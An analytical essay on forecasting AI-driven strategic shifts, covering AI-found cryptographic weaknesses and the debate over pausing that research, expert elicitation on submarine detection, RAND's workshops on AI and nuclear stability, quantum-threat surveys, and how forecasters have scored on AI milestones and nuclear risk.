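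Outsiders also learned of the results late. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the flaw in June, a month or more before the public heard of it. The companies chose not to publish exactly when they found the later weaknesses. A forecaster who uses public announcements to measure AI progress should therefore assume that actual capabilities are at least a month or two ahead of what has been announced.

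### How far the balance has shifted

An AI capability upsets a strategic balance only if it exists, works in practice, is held by a state, survives countermeasures and changes what leaders do. Such a capability now seems to exist for at least some cryptography. Two companies and the governments of two countries agree that the weaknesses are real, and the companies had little obvious reason to invent a problem that forces them to make an expensive migration.

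It is much less clear whether anyone can use the weaknesses to read messages in practice. Cryptographers call a scheme broken if an attack needs less work than its designers promised, even if the attack is still impossible to carry out. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The government said the threat is not "immediate and widespread", but outsiders cannot tell from this whether a practical attack is years away or already available to a rich state for use against a few valuable targets.

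There is no public evidence that any state is using the weaknesses, but defenders have already moved deadlines and bought new systems. We would expect leaders to react to a threat to submarines after somebody had built a working detection system, but they have a reason to act as soon as a weakness in encryption seems plausible, because messages recorded now could be decrypted later.

The nuclear consequences look limited for now. Militaries have long delivered secret keys in advance for their most important communications, which lets them use symmetric encryption. The discoveries have not visibly weakened that kind of encryption. But NSA addressed its warning to national security systems first, so it evidently thinks that some of them depend on codes they should replace. The balance between those who protect secrets and those who collect them has shifted in that the protectors have lost confidence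 in some of their codes, but there is no visible sign that the collectors can read more than before.

That could change quickly in either direction. If a practical attack became public next month, adversaries could read messages they have recorded over many years. If migration finishes first, the weaknesses will matter mainly for old recordings and for equipment that nobody replaced.

### Whether the research should pause

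In early December *The New York Times* reported that NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that NSA had already shut the research down and was proposing rules for any future work, including security clearances and a "first look" at findings. In a statement on 5 December, the companies did not mention a pause, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

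The case for a pause is that defenders can't replace their codes quickly, and a spy could steal or an employee could leak any new attack found before they finish. The two companies haven't published their methods, which suggests they accept part of this argument.

Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of the field, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. She argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories, so a pause would not prevent adversaries from making them. People also come to trust cryptography by seeing it survive attacks. The article discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but cryptographers without such an interest could make the same argument. Soghoian also thinks telling the companies to stop is unwise and wouldn't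 work.

Much depends on how soon somebody else would make the same discovery. If a rival has a 20 percent chance each year, it has about a 59 percent chance of succeeding during a four-year migration, whether or not American companies pause. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that the yearly chance could be high, but the evidence is weaker because they haven't said whether they found the same ones.

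Goldwasser's point about trust seems most convincing for the new standards. Billions of devices are about to depend on them, and it would be much better to find a flaw in 2027 than in 2035. A general pause would also have prevented the three lattice papers that supported the security of such systems. Her argument is weaker for RSA and elliptic curves, which defenders already know they have to abandon. They would learn little from another attack except how fast to move. A pause limited to attacks on these older systems might therefore avoid most of the drawbacks of a general pause, although techniques developed for one kind of mathematics can prove useful for another.

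NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it collects foreign secrets as well as protecting American ones. A "first look" would let it learn about weaknesses before the people who need to fix them. Soghoian asks whether NSA already knew about these weaknesses, a question only people with access to classified information can answer. He would prefer NIST to speak for the government and wants independent cryptographers to get briefings they can discuss in public.

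Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, was more optimistic in July. In a passage that Willison (2026) reposted, he argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, since the world was already choosing new ones. His exception was the case in which AI undermines all the hard mathematical problems that cryptography relies on at the same time. Published attacks and benchmark scores would be forecasters' main evidence of whether that is happening, and a pause or a secrecy rule would remove many of these sources.

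## What structured expert judgement has concluded

Nobody can test a sensor that engineers will build in the 2050s or calculate when somebody will finish a codebreaking machine, so forecasters who need a number usually ask specialists. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for turning specialists' judgements into probabilities. Specialists writing for the same Australian university within a year of each other reached opposite conclusions about submarines. A yearly survey on encryption gives much more definite numbers, but it covers only one of the ways in which codes could fail.

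### How an elicitation works

The organisers first choose the experts, and a careless choice can determine the panel's answer. A panel on submarine detection needs people who know sonar, oceanography, AI and naval operations, including some who disagree with each other. Former submariners may overestimate how well submarines can hide, and sensor engineers may overestimate how well sensors can find them.

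The organisers then have to word the question so precisely that nobody could later dispute the outcome. "Will the oceans become transparent?" is too vague. "Will any navy track three rival missile submarines at once for 30 days before 2045?" is better, though the navy would probably keep the answer secret. It also helps to break the question into parts that somebody knows about, such as battery life or the noise of a particular pump.

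Experts should give their probabilities privately before any discussion, because people tend to drift towards the most senior person's figure. Many organisers then let them compare reasons and revise their figures. For a quantity such as detection range, each expert usually gives 5th, 50th and 95th percentile estimates.

The organiser then has to combine the answers. If three experts put the chance of an event at 1, 10 and 60 percent, the average is about 24 percent and the median is 10. The average gives one confident expert a lot of influence, while the median would still be 10 if that expert had said 11 percent instead of 60. Neither is simply correct, so a careful organiser publishes the individual answers too.

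The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to give better experts more weight. The organisers add test questions to which they know the answers and the experts don't, such as the result of an unpublished sonar trial. An expert's three values divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain the truth 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the time. If *s* is the share of true answers that fell in an interval, *p* is the share that should have, and *N* is the number of test questions, the mismatch is

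*D* = 2*N* × Σ *s* ln(*s*/*p*)

The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, calculated from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Suppose that on ten test questions, one expert's intervals contain 0, 5, 4 and 1 of the true answers. *D* is about 1.5 and the score is about 0.68. An overconfident colleague, whose intervals contain 3, 2, 2 and 3, has a *D* of about 15 and a score of about 0.002. Cooke multiplies the score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, because any expert could include the true answers by giving wide enough ranges. Even with this reward for narrow ranges, the overconfident expert would have almost no influence.

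In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke re-examined 33 earlier studies, weighting experts by their scores on some of the test questions and checking the combined answers against the rest. The weighted answers usually did better than simple averages. But test questions need known answers, so questions about submarines would mostly have to concern present-day physics. Someone who knows exactly how far away today's sonar can detect a submarine may be no better than other experts at predicting what people will invent by 2050. None of the studies below used test questions.

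### An 80 percent chance of transparent oceans

Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (2020) asked in *Transparent Oceans?* whether science and technology would make the oceans transparent by the 2050s, meaning that sensors could detect large objects such as submarines anywhere in the water. The nine authors met four other specialists at a workshop on 21 and 22 May 2019. They considered broad fields of science instead of particular devices because they thought nobody can predict science in detail more than about a decade ahead.

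The team chose ten issues that could affect the answer, including batteries, underwater communication, new sensors, and a state's ability to join everything into one network. Each issue had two possible outcomes, roughly that progress would or would not be sufficient. The team gave each outcome a starting probability of 50 percent because it believed it had no prior information.

The team then judged how strongly the issues affected one another. For example, they thought that if underwater communication improved enough, there was a 75 percent chance that self-steering vehicles would be good enough too. They generally gave 90 percent to fields that had advanced rapidly without slowing, such as computing, and 75 percent to fields that had advanced steadily, such as batteries. The finished model had 13 of these links.

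Next they took evidence from 16 publications, rating most peer-reviewed papers as 95 percent reliable and reports from think tanks and magazines as 85 percent reliable. They turned each relevant finding into an opinion about one of the issues.

A program called Intelfuze combined all this using subjective logic, which Audun Jøsang of the University of Oslo developed to keep track of how much is unknown. An opinion consists of belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which add up to 1. If *a* is the starting probability, the probability of the outcome is

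*P* = *b* + *a* × *u*

Suppose a source that is 85 percent reliable suggests that an outcome is 90 percent likely. In a standard version of the method, *b* is 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765, *d* is 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.085, and the uncertainty, *u*, is the remaining 0.15. With a starting probability of 50 percent, *P* is 84 percent. If another independent source suggests the same thing, *u* falls to about 0.08 and *P* rises to about 87 percent.

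The full model gave an 80 percent chance of transparent oceans. The team also ran it without the advantage a navy gets from favourable geography, and without progress in hiding submarines.

| Version of the model | Chance that the oceans become transparent | Certainty of that estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All issues | 80% | 79% |
| No favourable geography | 71% | 70% |
| No progress in hiding | 88% | 77% |
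| Neither | 83% | 65% |

Bradbury and colleagues judged transparent oceans to be at least likely in most circumstances, and very likely in some. They also concluded that the task of hiding submarines "may be insuperable".

### What went into the 80 percent

Twelve of the 13 links favour detection, and one favours hiding. The team drew 29 opinions from its sources, by a count of the published table, and only two of them favour submarines. Some imbalance is reasonable, because a detection network needs many technologies. But a submarine can also hide in many ways, including quieter machinery, decoys and jamming, and the model combines them all into a single issue.

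A simple average, which is not the team's formula, shows how the division into issues can change the result. Two issues at 90 percent in favour of transparency and one, hiding, at 25 percent average 68 percent. If the modellers had split hiding into three issues at 25 percent each, the same evidence would have averaged 51 percent.

The conclusion about hiding has the same problem. The team inferred that progress in hiding would help submarines much less than it did in the Cold War, because it lowered the result only from 88 to 80 percent. But the size of that drop depends heavily on how much influence the team gave hiding when it built the model.

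Some of the evidence has little to do with submarines. One source is a paper about detecting sharks from traces of their DNA in seawater. The team rated it 95 percent reliable and took it to suggest a 90 percent chance that new sensors will be able to detect the next generation of quiet submarines. Even if the paper is entirely right about sharks, it provides almost no evidence about whether a steel hull leaves a chemical trace that anyone could follow. A reliability score can't correct for that, because it measures a source's soundness and not its relevance.

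Two sources also supplied 13 of the 29 opinions. Eight came from a think-tank report by Bryan Clark, including the only one about batteries, and five came from a paper by David Hambling. If the program treats opinions from one author as independent, the result will look more certain than it should.

Criticism of the 50 percent starting point matters less than it may appear to, because confident sources soon outweigh the starting value. By 2020, American missile submarines had spent sixty years at sea without a publicly known loss of concealment, and the formula for events that have never happened gives about a 33 percent chance of one in the next thirty years. In the example with two agreeing sources, starting from 33 percent instead of 50 would lower the answer by only about one percentage point.

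A bigger weakness is that the same people chose the issues, judged the links, and picked and interpreted the sources. The Strategist's *Editors' picks for 2017* (2017) mentions that Bradbury already thought the ocean might "become transparent" two years before the workshop. Another of the team's sources, the report of a 2016 conference co-hosted by the British security think tank BASIC, urged people to stop assuming that missile submarines were invulnerable. Both views may be right, but a panel of outsiders would have tested them better.

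Williams (2020), one of the co-authors, calls the model "inherently subjective" in *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* and expects people to change its structure, probabilities and evidence over time. She considers this a strength because readers can inspect every part. That is a fair defence, since critics can find the shark paper only because the team published its workings. Most experts who predict the future of submarines publish nothing similar.

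Similar judgements can produce very different answers when a model combines them differently. If transparency requires good enough sensors, vehicles, communications and integration, and each has an independent 75 percent chance, the chance of getting all four is 0.75⁴, or about 32 percent. In the Australian model, several favourable developments can each raise the final probability, and they don't all have to succeed, so this calculation doesn't correct its result. But the dense sensor network the team describes sounds as if it would fail if its batteries or communications did.

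The 32 percent estimate is probably too low even if each step has a 75 percent chance, because rapid progress in AI would make all four steps more likely. For example, if each step has a 95 percent chance under fast progress and a 55 percent chance under slow progress, and the two are equally likely, each step still has a 75 percent chance overall, but the chance of all four rises to about 45 percent.

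The question may also be too general. Cote (2019) argues in *Invisible nuclear-armed submarines, or transparent oceans?*, one of the team's sources, that whether submarines are getting harder to hide depends heavily on whose they are. The Australian team's run without favourable geography addresses part of this, but a single figure for "the oceans" still covers both a Chinese boat near Hainan and an American one in the mid-Pacific. A strategic shift also requires a state to build the network and leaders to act on it, so even an accurate 80 percent would not be the chance of such a shift.

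### Friedman's opposite answer

Norman Friedman, a naval analyst with a doctorate in theoretical physics, wrote a paper for the same university project in September 2019. Rory Medcalf, who wrote its foreword, later quoted Friedman to sum up its conclusion that missile submarines were "likely to become less vulnerable in the future". The paper is also a chapter in *The Future of the Undersea Deterrent* (Medcalf, Mansted and colleagues, 2020).

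Friedman focused more on the whole contest between the two sides than on sensors. Modern missiles fly so far that a submarine can stay near friendly forces and still reach its targets. More countries are buying submarines, and a satellite that could detect them probably couldn't tell one from another. An attacker might therefore waste weapons on the wrong boats, or sink one that belonged to a country outside the war. He also expected mining and other industry on the seabed to fill some waters with noise that could hide submarines, though he noted that the same industry might pay for sensor networks that incidentally detected them.

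Friedman suggested that better missile defence might threaten submarines' value more than any new way of finding them. If defences improve, each side needs more of its missiles to survive, so losing even a few boats matters more. The United States once had 41 missile submarines and now has 14, and Friedman estimated that only about four might be at sea at a time.

Both conclusions could be true, because Friedman looked about twenty years ahead and the Australian team more than thirty. Submarines could become safer until 2040 and then lose their cover. But the two forecasts differ on an important point, which is who benefits from better knowledge of the ocean. In the Australian model, only the searcher does. Friedman expected submarines to benefit too, because their commanders could use it to choose places where they would be hard to find. The Cold War partly supports him, because both hunters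 and submariners used what scientists learned about sound in the sea.

Friedman gave no probabilities, and his argument depends on his judgement alone. Some of his other predictions in the chapter look doubtful. He thought Japan would probably have nuclear weapons within a decade, and perhaps "a good deal sooner", but it still had none in late 2026. This is weak evidence about his knowledge of submarines, but it shows that expertise in one field doesn't guarantee good forecasts in a neighbouring one. In 2026 Sanchez reached a conclusion about detection much closer to Friedman's, after studying the individual technologies.

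### RAND's workshops on AI and nuclear war

RAND took a looser approach in May and June 2017, when it held three workshops on how AI might affect nuclear stability by 2040. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes the discussions. The Santa Monica workshop had 16 participants, many of them RAND researchers. The San Francisco workshop had 19, including prominent AI researchers and nuclear experts from the American weapons laboratories. The Arlington workshop had 15, including officials from the Army, the Defense Department and the State Department.

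Geist and Lohn sorted the opinions into three camps:

- "Complacents" thought that the tasks that could upset the nuclear balance were too hard for AI, partly because there was too little data.
- "Alarmists" thought that AI would make existing forces vulnerable, or that leaders would fear it had.
- "Subversionists" thought that much would depend on whether an opponent could trick the AI.

Participants at the San Francisco meeting disagreed about whether AI could find and target an enemy's retaliatory weapons. A group of mostly nuclear experts decided that it could. Another group, which included a leading specialist in neural networks that learn by trying to fool each other, disagreed. They thought most machine-learning systems were inherently easy to deceive, so a country could hide its launchers by fooling an enemy's AI. The people who knew AI best were therefore more doubtful about it,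 perhaps because they had seen more of its failures.

The participants broadly agreed that AI could seriously upset nuclear stability by 2040, and that the danger would be greatest just after AI made something new possible, when errors and misunderstandings were most likely. But nobody collected probabilities, and "significant potential to upset" stability could describe a 5 percent chance or a 60 percent one, so nobody will be able to score that conclusion in 2040. Geist and Lohn acknowledged that their AI engineers were probably more interested in safety than most of their colleagues, which may have left the Complacents underrepresented.

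Parts of the discussion were prescient. Some AI researchers suggested controlling military AI through the few factories that make advanced chips, although many others were sceptical. The United States began restricting exports of such chips to China in 2022. The emphasis on deception also anticipated much of the later debate about whether AI will help the side that is trying to hide.

AI progressed faster than some of the experts allowed for. A few participants expected AI to plateau once existing techniques matured, but there was no sign of a plateau eight years after the report. Geist and Lohn mentioned the computer game StarCraft as a challenge DeepMind's researchers were still working towards, and DeepMind's program beat two professional players in December 2018.

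The most important gap concerns the uses of AI. The participants mainly considered it as part of a sensor, a weapon or a team of advisers. Geist and Lohn did not discuss codebreaking and said little about AI making scientific discoveries of its own, which is how it shook confidence in cryptography in 2026. The choice of participants may partly explain this, since nuclear and AI specialists had no particular reason to ask what would happen to encryption.

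### When a quantum computer might break RSA

The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian organisation that studies financial risk, has published a survey of quantum-computing experts every year since 2019. The survey asks how likely it is that somebody will build a quantum computer able to factor a 2,048-bit RSA number within 24 hours. In the latest edition, Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, the 26 experts put the chance at 28 to 49 percent within 10 years and 51 to 70 percent within 15.

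The year before, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) reported that 32 experts had given 19 to 34 percent for 10 years. Each expert chooses a category such as "30 to 70 percent". The survey averages the bottom ends of the chosen categories to get the lower figure and the top ends to get the higher one, so the range is not a margin of error.

Ivezic's (2026) review, which has the same title as the latest survey, gives enough detail to reconstruct the 10-year answers approximately. The table assumes that the seven most doubtful experts all chose 1 to 5 percent.

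| Chance within 10 years | Number of experts |
|---|---|
| 1 to 5% | 7 |
| 5 to 30% | 6 |
| 30 to 70% | 7 |
| 70 to 95% | 4 |
| 95 to 99% | 1 |
| Above 99% | 1 |

The bottom ends of the ranges average 27.7 percent and the top ends 49.4 percent, which match the published figures. But the experts disagreed deeply. Seven thought such a machine very unlikely within ten years, while six thought it likely or nearly certain, so an organisation that plans around "28 to 49 percent" is using an average that many of them would reject.

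Two or three people changing category could noticeably move the averages, as Ivezic warns, but that would not explain the whole rise since the previous survey. If three people moved from "5 to 30 percent" to "30 to 70 percent", the higher average would rise by less than 5 points. It actually rose by 15, which would have required about ten people to make that move. But the panel shrank by six, so some of the rise may have come from different people answering.

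The labels are also confusing. Mosca and Piani call the higher figure "optimistic" because people who build quantum computers want them soon. Bernstein (2025), a cryptographer, pointed out on a mailing list that an early machine is bad for security. He was replying to an author of a study for Germany's information-security agency, who had just clarified the study's "conservative" estimate after at least one reader misunderstood it. Its authors expected such computers within 16 years "with high probability".

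Nobody on the latest panel worked in China, although the experts considered it the country most likely to challenge North America's lead. Most of the 22 who answered a question about secret research thought it could shift the date by two years or more. The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (2024) discloses that the people who ran the survey also work for evolutionQ, a company that sells protection against quantum computers. Their commercial interest could influence whom they invite and how they present the results, though it doesn't change the experts' answers.

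While the survey was under way, engineers were also revising their estimates of how large a quantum computer must be to break RSA-2048. An analysis first posted in 2019 put the number at 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) describes a twentyfold reduction in May 2025 and a later design that needs fewer than 100,000. Ivezic notes that this design and several other important results appeared only after the experts had answered. Many of them might have answered differently a few weeks later, although a smaller machine may still be extremely hard to build, so the expected date won't necessarily move as fast as the number of qubits.

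Other methods lead to later dates. *Quantum Horizon* (2026), a study of the threat to cryptocurrencies, compared expert surveys, which centred on about 2038 to 2040, with an estimate from engineering trends, which centred on about 2052. Weighting them equally gave a median of 2046, a date that is not especially likely under either method. The combined forecast gave about a one-in-six chance by 2035, nearly 30 percent by 2040 and about 60 percent by 2050. These probabilities are more useful than the median, which could be misread as a date on which the two methods agree.

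The survey's question is too narrow to cover every machine that could break current encryption. According to Ivezic, breaking elliptic-curve cryptography takes only about half as many qubits as breaking RSA of comparable strength, so a machine could defeat much of the internet's encryption and still not count. A machine that took a week to factor the number would not count either, though a government might wait that long to read a rival's most important messages.

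More importantly, the survey covers only quantum computers and not a mathematical break, although Wade (2026) writes in *Quantum poses the next big cybersecurity threat. Urgent preparation is needed* that recent advances in AI have raised concerns about widely used cryptography. If we assume, again only as an illustration, an independent 20 percent chance of a mathematical break within ten years, the survey's range of 28–49 percent rises to 42–59 percent.

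### Why long-range answers are hard to check

Elicitation can show what experts disagree about and how widely. A forecaster can use the Australian model without accepting its 80 percent figure, for example by altering the judgement about underwater communication and seeing how much the result changes. The quantum survey shows a split between doubters and believers that a single estimate from a well-known scientist would have hidden.

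Structured expert judgement can't show whether experts are accurate about a single event decades away. Suppose one expert gives a 10 percent chance that the oceans will be transparent by 2055, meaning that submarines can no longer hide in them, and another gives 30 percent. If submarines can still hide in 2055, the evidence favours the first expert by only 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3 to 1, so we would still hardly know whose judgement to trust.

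Fifty independent questions that could be settled within a few years would make it much easier to tell which expert's forecasts were better. If one expert had given each event a 10 percent chance, the other had given each 30 percent, and five of the fifty happened, the evidence would favour the first expert by more than 300 to 1. Nobody has a record of settled forecasts behind an 80 percent chance of transparent oceans, as meteorologists do for an 80 percent chance of rain.

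## How forecasters have scored on AI, weapons and nuclear risk

Many forecasts about weapons and AI can already be scored, but almost none about nuclear war can. Forecasters usually underestimated AI and overestimated new hardware.

### Scoring a probability

The most common measure of accuracy is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

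Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster who gives an event an 80 percent chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

Forecasters can be perfectly calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as their stated probabilities imply, and still not be useful. If it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who says "30 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. That forecaster's Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.21. An equally well-calibrated forecaster who says 90 percent on a third of mornings and zero on the rest scores 0.03.

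Scoring works poorly for rare events. Suppose 20 independent events each have a 5 percent chance of happening, and one forecaster says 5 percent every time while another says 1 percent. The second forecaster scores slightly better each time an event doesn't happen. There is a 36 percent chance that none of the 20 happens, in which case the less accurate forecaster gets the better overall score.

To see how many questions it takes to tell them apart, we can add up the evidence. An event that happens favours the 5 percent forecaster by 5 to 1. One that doesn't happen favours the other by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04 to 1. On average, each question therefore adds

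0.05 × ln(0.05/0.01) + 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.99) ≈ 0.041

to the logarithm of the odds in favour of the better forecaster. Odds of 20 to 1 have a logarithm of about 3.00, so it takes about 73 independent questions, on average, to reach them.

Luck still matters a lot after 73 questions. The odds are about 36 to 1 if four of the events happen and 7 to 1 if only three do. The chance that at least four happen is roughly even. With Brier scores alone, it would take about 475 questions for the expected gap between the two forecasters to reach twice its standard error.

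The questions also have to be independent. Someone could write 73 questions about which navies will be able to track which submarines by 2035, but a single new sensor could settle most of them.

### Old forecasts of military technology

In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory graded 81 predictions about 2020 from five works written in the 1990s. These works included a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists independently scored the predictions in their own fields, from 0 for "not true at all" to 1 for "entirely true". Kott and Perconti then settled disagreements, giving extra weight to the scientists who knew the subject best.

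The average score was 0.76. Predictions about gathering and handling information averaged 0.87, while those about vehicles, weapons and protection averaged 0.65. Predictions about weapons that fire at visible targets, including lasers and electromagnetic guns, scored lowest, at 0.50.

These marks are high partly because the standard was lenient. A prediction counted as true if any advanced country had a fully tested system by 2020, offered one for sale, or used one experimentally. Upsetting a strategic balance would require fielding the system on a much larger scale. Early arrivals also counted, so a prediction for 2020 got full marks if the technology appeared in 1998. Kott and Perconti mention an earlier study by Fye and colleagues that required the event to occur within 30 percent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. For a 1995 prediction about 2020, that would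 mean between mid-2012 and mid-2027. Only 14 percent of forecasts looking 11 or more years ahead passed that test.

Kott and Perconti left out naval and nuclear technology, so their 0.95 average for sensing provides little evidence about submarines. They also didn't count technologies that arrived without anyone predicting them. They call this just as serious a failure, and it is arguably more serious for a forecaster worried about strategic surprise.

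In a book published in 2000, Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst at Brookings, rated how fast 29 military technologies would advance by 2020. In *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* (2018), he assessed those forecasts and looked for things he had missed. On his scale, "moderate" meant improvements of up to a few tens of percent, "high" meant roughly 50 to 100 percent, and "revolutionary" meant doing important tasks that had previously been impossible.

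| Forecast made in 2000 | Technologies | Right | Progress was slower | Progress was faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 19 | 17 | 0 | 2 (radar sensors, missiles) |
| High | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 (robotics) |
| Revolutionary | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

O'Hanlon got 19 of his 29 forecasts right. By his own scoring, someone who had answered "moderate" every time would have got 24 right but missed the revolution in computer hardware and software, which O'Hanlon predicted. So a count of correct answers is a poor guide to which forecaster would have been more useful.

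All eight of his "high" forecasts were wrong. He expected too much of chemical and biological sensors, laser communications and several kinds of weapon. He underestimated robotics, which became revolutionary mainly because small, cheap computers improved many machines at once and the wars after 2001 gave armed forces a strong reason to use drones. He had judged each technology separately and so underestimated what they could do together. Recent studies that dismiss submarine sensors one at a time have the same weakness.

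His other large miss, which wasn't on the list, was failing to foresee how vulnerable much better computers, which he had expected, would make the armed forces that relied on them. He thinks this vulnerability may have been the most consequential development of the period.

O'Hanlon's ratings are also the closest thing in these studies to a graded forecast of submarine detection. In 2000 he rejected claims that the oceans would become transparent and expected only moderate progress in sonar and magnetic detection. In 2018 he left both ratings unchanged and judged that submarines were probably getting quieter faster than sonar was improving. This supports the sceptics only modestly, because he gave no probability and graded his own forecast. An analyst using public sources in 1970 would also probably have reached the same verdict, even though the US Navy was trailing Soviet submarines at the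 time.

### AI milestones

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. Its 169 participants were domain experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy in earlier tournaments. Of the tournament's 172 questions, the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 to have known answers. Both groups had given low probabilities to what happened in AI.

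| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

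The four results aren't independent, because the same advances in language models produced all of them. If they were independent, they would favour the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1. Across the whole tournament, the two groups were about equally accurate.

The forecasters made the opposite mistake on climate technology, expecting faster progress than occurred. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity also cost much more than either group had predicted. Seven of O'Hanlon's errors were of this kind too, which suggests that predicted dates for new equipment call for more caution than those for new software. But robotics is a large exception, and a few dozen cases can't establish a general rule.

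Individual participants also failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The group's median forecast did better, and there is weak evidence that it beat the no-change method. The no-change method scores well because most things change slowly, but it can never predict a shift.

The institute now runs monthly surveys, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025) introduces. In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems each with a million-dollar prize. The experts gave 10 percent by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025).

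The two nearer figures are close to what you would expect from the past rate of solutions alone. Mathematicians had solved one of the problems in the 25 years since the prizes began. At that rate, the chance of another solution would be about 9 percent by the end of 2027 and 19 percent by the end of 2030. The experts may not have reasoned this way, but their answers implied that AI would do little to speed up mathematics in the next few years.

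In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis concerns how prime numbers are distributed and was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that a week earlier, forecasters had still expected the result in 2035.

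Users of Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, were more open to AI being involved. In November 2025, on a question posted by isinlor (2020), they gave a 38 percent chance that AI would solve the next Millennium Prize Problem. But they didn't expect anyone, human or AI, to solve one until 2031. In mid-2026, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was December 2035. That question requires a peer-reviewed proof by an AI working alone, so Alpöge's proof doesn't make the forecast wrong, though it makes the date look late.

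The panel's forecasts moved up in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey held from 20 April to 11 May. In one question, panellists forecast the longest software task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI could complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR, the organisation that measures this, reported a model that had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was most of the progress the panel expected by the end of the year.

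The same panel gave an 80 percent chance that most of its members would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. This meant a system better than nine out of ten professionals in every mostly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. If this happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Nobody can score those dates yet, but the panel's record on nearer questions gives reason to suspect they are too late. The panel's newest published survey, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, covers AI's possible effects on health and wealth, which will also take years to score.

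Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, experts somewhat less, and Todd's own forecasts were also too slow. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised within six months arrived in six to eighteen months.

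Kott and Perconti found that predictions about information technology were unusually accurate, which seems to conflict with this. But their method gave a full score to any prediction that came true earlier than forecast, so it couldn't detect when forecasters had underestimated the speed of progress.

Forecasters would probably be right to move their AI dates earlier for questions that depend mainly on AI's ability in mathematics, as codebreaking does. The recent errors are weaker evidence for moving every date, because they all come from one period of rapid progress and so are closer to one large surprise than to dozens of separate ones. They also don't show how long it takes to put quieter drones or longer-lasting batteries in the sea.

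### Nuclear risk

Bridget Williams and colleagues surveyed 110 experts and 41 superforecasters for a 2024 study, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, from the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. The median expert put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 at 5 percent, and the median superforecaster put it lower.

Five percent over 20 years is about a quarter of one percent a year. We would learn almost nothing about whose figure was better from a single quiet 20-year period, and 73 such periods would take 1,460 years.

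In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the settled short-term questions and their views about catastrophes by 2100. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. The superforecasters' record, including their mistakes about AI, therefore gives little reason to prefer either their lower figure for nuclear war or the experts' higher one.

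In their pilot study, the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), Kwong, Bartoux and Acton asked about specific crises instead. They held three workshops in 2024, on North Korea, Russia and China. Thirty-six people completed the exercise, including nuclear specialists, country experts and skilled forecasters. Participants in each workshop considered four imaginary crises set in 2029 in which 25 people had already died.

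The participants estimated the chance of moving up each step of a ladder:

1. 100 more people die.
2. The adversary puts its nuclear forces on alert.
3. The adversary uses a nuclear weapon in the region.
4. The United States uses one.
5. The adversary attacks an American state with one.

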